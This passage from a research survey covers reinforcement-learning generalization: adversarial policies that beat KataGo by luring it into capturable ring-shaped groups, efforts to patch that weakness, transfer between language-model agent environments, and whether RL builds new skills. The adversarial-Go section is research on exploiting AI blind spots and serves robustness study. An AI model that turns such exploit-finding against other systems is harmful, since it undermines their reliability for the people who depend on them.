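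Researchers are still trying to put such ideas into words. The best-known example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished commentators. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) compares the position after this move with the positions after three strong alternatives and identifies three properties that only AlphaGo's move produces.

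Professional players also seem to have adopted ideas from machines. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the outcomes in different parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games this measure was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then rose, and peaked in 2016–2019. Since then professionals have left more of the board unsettled than before, as strong programs do. But the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it. Unsettled positions also don't show skill by themselves, because random moves produce even more of them for most of the game.

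### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a connected group by occupying the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

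The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

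One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other people have since used the strategy against several more. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo, though it was at a disadvantage because its search assumed that the opponent would play like KataGo. Even so, the person who worked out what the weakness was could use it much more widely than the adversary, which had found it by trial and error.

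KataGo evidently had not learned that the rules for capturing a group are the same when the group forms a ring. Its developer suggested that the network had learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which stops working when the group is large. ELF OpenGo had a similar gap. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that it often mishandled ladders, a common pattern that human novices learn early. KataGo's designers used human knowledge to fill this gap, giving the network an input that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder.

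### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games with a variation on the same strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two other defences on later versions of KataGo. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a successful attack and KataGo then practised against it. The other replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program.

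| Defended program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attacks used some form of ring. The defences did help, since attacks required more computation and one nearly stopped working when KataGo searched more. KataGo may also have improved since May 2024. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. An adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit.

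Humans may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found, because an attacker can't play for months against an unchanging copy of a human champion. KataGo's weakness was also hard to find. As far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the roughly three years since the program's release. Ring-shaped groups are presumably rare in ordinary games, so misjudging them would have little effect on KataGo's win rate. The world-model theorem allows for such errors, because its limits on error are loose for rare events.

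KataGo practised on many examples of the attack and learned to beat the ones it had met, but slightly different rings defeated it again. It therefore fails the test in which only the surface changes. According to Tseng and colleagues, the defence is easy to explain to a novice, and humans find the variations about equally easy to handle.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network is the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same habits and blind spots, so neither side punishes mistakes they both make. They suggest training against a population of different opponents, which might discover such weaknesses without human help.

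Many professionals use KataGo to analyse their games, even though it lacks something every expert knows. Self-play tests a program's judgement very thoroughly in the positions that arise during training, but hardly at all in others. Professionals mostly use KataGo to study ordinary positions, where its advice is excellent, but its strength there is little evidence of how well it will judge positions that its training games seldom reached.

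### What other tasks lack

Go and CoinRun have nearly perfect verifiers. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a CoinRun agent either gets the coin or doesn't. The failures here therefore differ from those of programs that pass weak tests. To learn to follow the coin, the CoinRun agent needed levels where heading right and heading for the coin led to different results. A stricter check would not have helped, because the check was already correct.

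Games also offer almost unlimited practice. The CoinRun agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels played about two million different ones. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, and someone had to find each one in real software. A game also restarts instantly after a loss, unlike a company's running systems. Most practical work also lacks a complete check for success, so an agent can fail both because its tests miss errors and because its training tasks are too similar.

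More practice on the same kind of task does not solve the second problem. KataGo trained on an enormous number of games and still lacked experience of rings, while the CoinRun agents improved greatly when 2% of their levels had a coin in an unusual place. Developers of other agents can also vary whatever usually accompanies success, but they have to know what that is. It was easy to see in CoinRun, but finding it in Go took a specially trained adversary.

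## Whether language-model agents carry training over to new environments

Unlike the game-playing agents, a language model already has broad abilities when reinforcement learning begins. Training in one environment can improve or damage those abilities, so a fair test compares the model's scores before and after that training.

How much the new tasks differ from the training tasks also matters. Harder tasks in the same environment differ least, such as difficult faults in the payroll program for an agent that can already repair simple ones. A new environment that requires similar skills, such as the invoicing program, differs more, and a different domain, such as booking a journey, differs even more. The CoinRun and Procgen tests involved only small differences, since all their levels came from the same generators.

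### Training in one environment

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three billion and seven billion parameters in five simulated environments: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid of rooms (BabyAI). They used GRPO to train a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five and averaged the results over eight attempts at each task.

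Within an environment, training carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained larger model solved them. On the hard WebShop tasks, that model scored 17.4% before training, 77.5% after training only on the easy tasks, and 81.4% after training on the hard tasks themselves. Much of the gain may come from learning how to operate the shop, which easy and hard tasks require equally. In SearchQA, training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4% to only 21.1%, but even training on the hard questions raised it to only 27.0%.

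Between environments, much less carried over. The table gives the changes for the larger model, in percentage points.

| Trained in | Change there | Average change elsewhere | Best result elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | SearchQA, +1.0 |
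| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | SearchQA, −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | WebShop, −18.3 |

The five copies gained an average of 41.5 points in the environments where they had trained and 3.4 points in other environments. The test sets had only 90 to 400 tasks, so a change of two or three points could be due to chance.

The large changes are more informative. Training in SearchQA helped the model in WebShop, where it had not trained, because both require searching. In an example that Xi and colleagues describe, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search box and got irrelevant products, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked them out of the results.

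BabyAI training had the opposite effect on the larger model. BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and therefore chose badly in WebShop, which doesn't provide one. This would resemble the CoinRun agent's reliance on the coin's usual location. But after the same training, the smaller model gained 13 points in WebShop and lost most of the little ability it had in ALFWorld, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

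Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments in turn, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually learned the second environment about as well as a model trained only in that one, and its score in the first fell by about two points on average. Some pairs did worse. For example, an agent trained in TextCraft dropped from 80.9% to 71.6% in that environment after further training in SearchQA. Order also affected scores in environments the agent had not trained in. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than training in the reverse order.

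Training in all five environments, either one after another or mixed together, produced a single model that did well in all of them. This is useful to developers, but it is not evidence of transfer, because the model was tested only in environments it had trained in.

### When other abilities decline

Liu and colleagues had worse results with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the simulated laboratory SciWorld, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They started with two versions of the model. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other had been mid-trained to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own earlier attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each version in one environment and tested it in the others. Scores rose in the training environment but fell in 16 of the 18 tests in other environments.

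Some of these falls were in recently learned skills. The WebShop version had just learned to use the shop, and its score there dropped from 34.4% to about 15% after training in ALFWorld or Sokoban. Xi and colleagues' models had no such earlier training to forget when they entered their first environment. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but the mid-trained version also got worse at Sokoban, which it had never practised.

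Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environment that were associated with smaller losses. They measured state richness by the average number of characters the agent read at each step, and planning by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps. The results for the mid-trained version were as follows.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change there | Average change elsewhere |
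|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training in the two environments with both rich states and long plans did the least damage to performance in other environments. Realism seemed to matter less. ALFWorld's household chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory work much more than Sokoban's box puzzles do, yet the model scored 13.0% in SciWorld after training in Sokoban and 10.0% after training in ALFWorld.

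With only four environments, many other properties would fit the same ranking. The size of the training gain could be one, since training in ALFWorld produced both the largest gain there and the largest losses elsewhere. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model for longer in Sokoban, until its gain there reached 68.4 points. It still scored higher in WebShop than the model trained in ALFWorld (36.9% to 30.5%), but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, which eliminated its advantage over the ALFWorld model there. Richness and planning may well matter, but this is weak evidence that they do.

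### Irrelevant details and written reasoning

A better test changes one property of the environment and leaves the rest alone. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to what the agent read in about half of its training attempts. An agent told to slice an apple might also read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor in the room showed a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

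Scores in other environments rose in 11 of 15 pairings and fell in three, with an average gain of about 2.8 points. The mid-trained model that practised in WebShop, for example, went from 17.0% to 25.8% in ALFWorld. This was the only pairing in which the agent scored higher than before reinforcement learning; in the others, the added text at best reduced the loss in score.

Liu and colleagues take the result as support for richness. It could also mean that varied text stops an agent from relying on the exact wording of its training environment, much as moving the coin in a few levels stopped the CoinRun agent from relying on the coin's position. The two explanations lead to different advice, because if it is variation that helps, a long description that never changes would do little good.

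Written reasoning made a larger difference in some cases. When the WebShop version trained in ALFWorld without writing out its reasoning, it scored slightly higher in ALFWorld (77.0% instead of 73.0%) but much lower in WebShop (0.8% instead of 15.2%). The drop could not be predicted from its training score. The mid-trained version's score fell further, from 30.5% to 1.0%. In four other pairings, three of them tested on Sokoban, the agent without written reasoning did better.

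Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that acts directly on what it reads can succeed with habits that fit only one environment, while one that reasons first has a chance to notice that the situation is different. This is plausible, but they switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so the experiment does not separate the effect of reasoning during training from its effect during testing.

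### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

These losses seem to contradict the common finding that reinforcement learning preserves a model's general abilities better than imitation does. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce example responses. Liu and colleagues report that Huan and colleagues compared the two methods in 2025 on tasks that need only a single response, and found that reinforcement learning kept more of the model's ability in other domains. Xi and colleagues cite several works in support of a similar view, including one by Chu and colleagues, also from 2025.

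Both findings can be right, because the earlier one only compares how much each method loses. If a model solves 40% of the problems in an unrelated field before training, and would solve 25% after imitation or 35% after reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning preserves more of its ability but still reduces it. The two findings also involve different tasks. An agent has to act over many turns in the format its environment accepts, so a model could keep all its knowledge and still fail in a new environment because it has learned the wrong habits.

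Reinforcement learning probably damages a model's other skills less than imitation does, because it trains on the model's own attempts. The model was already fairly likely to produce those attempts, so a small change to the weights can be enough to favour the successful ones, whereas imitation may push the model towards text it would hardly ever have written. But a reward for buying the right product doesn't protect skills that shopping doesn't use.

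Liu and colleagues' mid-training experiment shows that the effects of imitation can also appear late. Mid-training protected performance in the environments it covered. Later training in Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% without mid-training, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The mid-training examples from WebShop were the model's own attempts, including failures, so seeing how the shop responds was apparently enough to protect the score.

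The mid-training examples did not include Sokoban. The mid-trained version at first scored 14.1% on it, slightly above the other version's 12.5%. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, its score fell to 9.0%, while the other version's was almost unchanged at 12.8%. Developers who test for lost abilities only after each stage of imitation could therefore miss harm from imitation that appears only after later training.

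### More environments or more practice

The models in both studies are small, and most were trained in one environment at a time, so the size of their losses doesn't reliably predict how much a large model trained in thousands of environments would lose. Developers need to know which kind of variety helps. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three things that researchers call "environment scaling": more attempts in a fixed benchmark, more tasks under the same rules, and new worlds with different rules.

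He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured these separately on models of four to 14 billion parameters. They defined the loss L as the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted the formula

L = K·D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the amount of one kind of training data, K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much of that data the model had. Each doubling of D multiplies the removable part of the loss by 2^(−α), so a larger α means faster improvement.

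| What doubles | α | Cut in the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as code repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants of the tools and rules within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |

In one software-repair experiment, He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 and the amount of computation fixed. When all 64 were variants of one repository, the model solved 18.0% of tasks in repositories it had not seen. With eight variants of each of eight repositories, it solved 26.1%. He and colleagues defend the ranking but not the exact values of α, and they note that a new repository with a working verifier may cost too much to be the best use of a budget. They also tested models only within the domain they were trained on, such as software.

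An agent apparently needs a certain amount of practice in each environment before adding more environments helps. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) generated 64 artificial apps with databases and tools, and trained 849 models on different selections of tasks. For a nine-billion-parameter model, training on eight apps gave the best results when there were 64 to 512 tasks in all, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. With many tasks, it also helped to fill the databases with distracting records, which fits Liu and colleagues' result with irrelevant text.

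The models learned by imitation, because reinforcement learning for every selection would have taken too many resources. A larger model made up to four attempts at each task, and the smaller ones learned from the first attempt that passed. This is still success-driven search, although the larger model did the searching. After training on the full collection, the nine-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.4% to 77.0% on the harder tasks of AppWorld, a separate benchmark in which agents use everyday apps. Training by imitation can therefore carry over well to new environments when the examples are varied.

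Larger models gained less. With the number of training tasks fixed at 32,768, a four-billion-parameter model scored 6.6 points higher on AppWorld when the tasks covered more apps and databases than when they included more instructions per app. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 0.3 points. On ASTRA-Bench, another test of app use, the largest model scored slightly below its untrained score of 80.2% after training on either set of tasks. Only training on the full collection raised its score, to 82.3%.

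Reinforcement learning in artificial environments has had mixed results. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes training in 526 of them. Szot and colleagues report that this method raised scores on BFCL, a benchmark of calling software functions, from 33.5% to 40.8% for a four-billion-parameter model, but only from 41.3% to 42.3% for an eight-billion-parameter one.

Training in a single environment can sometimes carry over to a new one that works the same way. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), agents learned to answer questions by searching a fictional world, then did about as well in other fictional worlds that shared no facts with the first. Memorized answers would not have helped there, so the agents must have learned how to search. But they searched every world the same way, so this was an easier change than the one from BabyAI to WebShop.

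Evidence of transfer to a different domain is scarcer. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 25,000 real programming problems with one trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments. The second model did better on mathematics, which neither had practised in this training. The training sets differed in both the source of the problems and the number of environments, so variety may not fully explain the difference. Mathematics is also fairly closely related to programming.

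### What laboratories report

Some developers now train in thousands of environments. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes training a 560-billion-parameter model in over 10,000 environments from more than 20 domains, and credits their variety for the model's ability to use unfamiliar tools. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes 1,827 artificial environments, alongside about 80,000 tasks in programming, search and data analysis that use real tools. DeepSeek kept only the tasks in the artificial environments that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, because it could not have learned from the others. The company says that its reinforcement learning did not include the environments and tools in its tool-use benchmarks, and takes the benchmark results as evidence of transfer.

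These models do well on tools they have not practised with, so the sharp losses in the small experiments are evidently not inevitable. But a finished model's score reflects pretraining, mid-training, imitation and reinforcement learning together. Attributing the success to the variety of environments would require a comparison with a model given the same amount of training in fewer environments, as in He and colleagues' experiment. The new tools may also be very similar to those used in training, when the training set already includes thousands of tools.

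*MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes a model trained on programming tasks in four simple harnesses and tested in three others, including the widely used Codex and Claude Code. Its average success rate in the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66% during training. The model had therefore learned something about programming that did not depend on one set of tools, although the test tasks were still programming. Xiaomi's main training run also improved scores in office work, visual design and computer security, but it included tasks from each of these fields, so those gains are not evidence of transfer between them. A grading model also compared the successful attempts with one another, so the rewards reflected more than pass or fail.

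When a developer does not disclose its training environments, outsiders cannot tell how far its model's training carries over to new ones. A high score on a new benchmark might come from general skill or from practice on a close imitation of that benchmark. A low score might mean that the model lost an ability during training or never had it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without the scores from before reinforcement learning, and a developer that publishes only the benchmarks on which its model improved would leave out the kind of loss that Liu and colleagues found. Outsiders can still build an environment with unusual rules after a model's release and count how many attempts the model needs. This would measure how well the model adapts, but it would not show which part of its training was responsible.

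## Whether rewarding success creates new skills or selects old ones

A model that starts solving a problem after reinforcement learning may have gained a new skill, or it may only have become more likely to use one it already had. If training only selects among skills the base model already has, a developer who wants an agent with new abilities needs a better base model. If training can build new skills, a pass-or-fail reward could give an agent abilities well beyond anything in its training text.

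### The case for selection

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for selection. It compares models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, with k as high as 1,024. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up as k rose into the tens or hundreds, and then passed them. The pattern was the same in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

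A test with only two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, which is possible because the model uses the same weights for both problems. The average pass@k over the two problems is then as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
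|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one good answer, but it will never solve the second problem, however many attempts it makes. The base model overtakes it at 14 attempts.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others throughout training.

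| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps helped almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. After that, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on new ones, so most of the later gain did not transfer. Meanwhile, the share of new problems the model could solve in 256 attempts kept falling.

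The trained models also solved few problems that were beyond their base models. On a 30-question mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 questions given enough attempts, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model also solved 19 of them.

A base model given hundreds of attempts at a problem will sometimes guess the correct answer, so Wen and colleagues proposed counting only attempts with correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by hand. For each model, they took school mathematics problems that it solved in less than 5% of attempts and read every derivation that led to a correct answer. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's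 success on these problems, although the hand checks covered few problems.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's responses resembled those the base model was most likely to write, but this evidence is weaker. They tested only two problems. They also measured how probable the responses were under the base model using perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a response and can therefore miss a single decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token that the base model would choose one time in a million, its perplexity rises by only about 1.4%.

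The experiments give stronger evidence that training failed to widen the range of solvable problems than that it narrowed that range. In a comparison of six training methods at an early stage of training, models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the new competition problems, and all six beat it on an easier benchmark. The narrowing seems to come mostly with longer training. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and answered in a single turn, with no chance to act, see the result and try something else. Yue and colleagues suggest that training over several turns might give a model new experience to learn from.

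They found that one method, distillation, did widen the range. It trains a model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. A distilled seven-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model at every k tested. Its new methods came from the teacher, so this result fits the selection view, but it also shows that a small model's size does not fix its range.

### Problems the model never solves

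Programs such as AlphaZero discovered strategies that no human had taught them, so reinforcement learning can do more than select existing skills. Yue and colleagues argue that language models differ because they can write vastly more responses than a Go program has moves, and nearly all of those responses are nonsense. Pretraining makes sensible responses likely enough for some to pass, but it also keeps the search close to what the base model would have written. If no attempt at a problem passes, there is no success to reinforce.

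This argument assumes that a model can improve on a problem only by practising it, but practising an easier problem also changes the weights. Suppose a problem has three parts and the model gets each part right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in a thousand attempts, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. It will solve a similar two-part problem once in a hundred attempts, and about 8% of groups will contain a success. If practice on two-part problems makes the model 80% reliable on each part, it will then solve 51% of three-part problems without having trained on any.

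Developers start with problems the model sometimes solves and make them harder as it improves, which they call a curriculum. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds harder problems automatically by joining existing ones, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. The first might be to find the greatest common factor of 12 and 18, and the second might use that number as the side of a square. After training that included two-part problems, models of four sizes did much better on three-part problems than models trained only on the original ones. An eight-billion-parameter model rose from 46.4% to 73.7%, and the gains across the four sizes ranged from 10 to 29 points.

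Joining problems also makes the verifier stricter, because a model that guesses has to guess right on both. The verifier still checks only the final answer, but a pass is better evidence that the first part was right too.

A curriculum helps only if the easier problems exercise the skills that the harder ones need. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) applies this point to composition, arguing that a task can be within a model's reach even if the model has never produced a complete solution, because it may already have the separate skills required. The paper also describes a mathematics experiment in which reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they could already plan. On more novel problems, the models hit a "coverage wall" because their planning was weak, and reliable calculation did not help when their plans did not include the right calculations.

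### Learning to combine functions

The best-known evidence that rewarding success does more than select old skills comes from an experiment on made-up functions. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes adjacent duplicate letters, turning "boss" into "bos". Another adds the reversed string to the end, turning "bos" into "bossob". Applying them to "boss" in that order gives "bossob", but the opposite order gives "bosob". To answer correctly, a model has to apply both functions properly and in the right order.

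The training had two stages. In the first, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was given the definition of one function at a time and predicted its output. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct responses, removed the definitions from the questions, and trained the model on the resulting pairs, so that it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, the problems gave only the names of one function or two combined, and the model received a pass or fail for each answer. The test problems combined functions that the second stage had left out, so the model had learned each function but had not been trained on combinations of them.

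| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Practice on pairs therefore carried over to triples, and to some extent to four functions, where accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%. A fully reliable method of combining functions would still score higher. If 64% on pairs meant that the model applied each function correctly 80% of the time, it should solve about 51% of triples. Longer chains can produce longer strings, though, which may make each function harder to apply.

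The second and third rows both show success-driven search on the same kind of problem. Imitation used only the accepted attempts, whereas reinforcement learning also made the failures less likely. This may explain the gap, but the two methods differed in other ways, such as how often the model's weights changed between attempts.

Yuan and colleagues also repeated the pass@k comparison. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the base model shrank as k grew, as it had for Yue and colleagues. On harder problems the lead widened, and with five functions it grew from about 4 points at one attempt to 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier tests used problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts, so training provided little incentive to learn anything new.

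The change in the model's mistakes supports this. Before practice on pairs, more than half of its responses to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining failures were errors in applying a single function.

It is less clear that the skill was new to Llama. The first stage contained about 116,000 examples, each with only one function, which may have trained the model to answer as if every problem had only one. Llama had presumably been trained on a lot of code before that, and code often combines functions. Reinforcement learning could therefore have restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed. The pass@k comparison can't settle this, because its baseline is the model after the first stage.

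*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling the pretraining as well. The researchers pretrained a small model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training the model to imitate correct attempts helped less. Its performance improved early on and then levelled off. This is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can build a strategy from simpler steps, because the researchers knew everything in the model's pretraining data. The experiment is also further from practical work, because the model only rewrote symbols.

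### Carrying the skill to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues next asked whether the ability to combine string functions would help with Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic on a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 as 95 + 18 − 14. They taught a model to solve Countdown problems with two numbers, gave it reinforcement learning only on strings, and then tested it on Countdown problems with three or more numbers.

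The model solved about 17% of three-number Countdown problems before the string training and 35% after training that included pairs of functions. Training only on single functions raised the score to about 20%, so most of the gain came from practice at combining functions. On four-number problems, the model that had practised pairs solved only about 6%, but the others solved almost none. Another model that had practised pairs but had not learned Countdown failed completely. The training transferred a way of combining known steps, which helped only when the model already knew the steps.

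Some combinations are harder to learn than others, even within one task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted Countdown solutions by the shape of their calculations. The shapes include balanced ones such as (a + b) × (c − d), where two calculations of equal size feed into a third, and ones that lean to the right such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), where each calculation sits inside the next on the right-hand side. Trained models learned to solve problems with more numbers and with shapes they had not practised, but they learned balanced shapes first and remained weak on those that lean to the right. This may be because a model that generates text from left to right has to write the first number of such an expression before it has worked out the rest. An average score over all the problems would hide this weakness.

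### Practising the parts or the whole

Results were much worse when models were trained on each skill separately. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical skills and tested it on problems that needed both. For one pair, the model was trained to find the greatest common factor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial. It then had to find the greatest common factor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Factoring these into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4) shows that the answer is x² + 1.

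In Sun and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning greatly improved the separate skills, but in almost all cases the model still failed when it had to combine them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it failed because its training never rewarded combining skills. Their own model failed in the same way when it practised only single functions. However, Sun and colleagues' test was also harder. They deliberately avoided problems that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other, which is all that a chain of string functions requires. The lack of practice at combining skills probably explains much of the difference between the two results, but not necessarily all of it.

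He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of practice by training copies of the same model on tasks such as editing a list, with the same number of steps and a pass-or-fail reward. One copy practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3 because positions count from zero. Another practised sequences, such as making the same insertion, then deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1. The model must keep track of the list after each change to get the correct answer, 2, 5, 4, 3.

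The copy trained on sequences improved at sequences and did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on those. The copy trained on single operations gained a little on sequences that repeated one operation, and little or nothing on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. It did worst on tasks that required merging separate lines of work at the end, where its accuracy soon fell almost to zero as the tasks grew longer. The copy trained on whole tasks did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply. In a small trial with software function calls, practice on single calls again did not carry over well to requests that needed several.

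Part of the reason is that errors accumulate over a long task. He, Li and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can spoil the result:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single operations.

C measures how poorly the practice covers the situations that arise during the whole task. It is at least as large as the number of steps, and can be far larger. Suppose one case, such as deleting the last item in a list, makes up 0.1% of the single operations in training but 10% of the steps in real sequences. A model that always gets this case wrong, and everything else right, has an error rate of 0.1% in training. On a 20-step task, it will make at least one error about 88% of the time.

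Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier to explain. The first step of a sequence is a single operation, so if a mistake there always spoils the result, a model that is good at sequences must also be good at their first steps. This holds only for operations that occur as first steps in the training sequences. When agents are trained on sequences of actions, a high score on each action alone is weak evidence that they can complete the whole sequence.

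Practice on whole tasks doesn't help if the model can't solve any of them at the start. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models worked on chains of small algebra problems in which each result was used in the next problem. Models that had first imitated solutions to two-part chains then learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Models that could solve the separate parts but had seen no chains did not improve at all. *Select and Improve* argues that reinforcement learning extends an existing ability to combine parts but doesn't create that ability, and acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues.

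These results may conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning on problems with two functions, which a model with little practice at combining functions can sometimes solve. *Select and Improve* started it on chains of three to five parts, which a model that had never seen a chain would hardly ever solve. Both results are consistent with models being able to learn combination once they have a few successes. One could test this by repeating the second experiment with reinforcement learning on two-part chains first.

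### When the task needs something new

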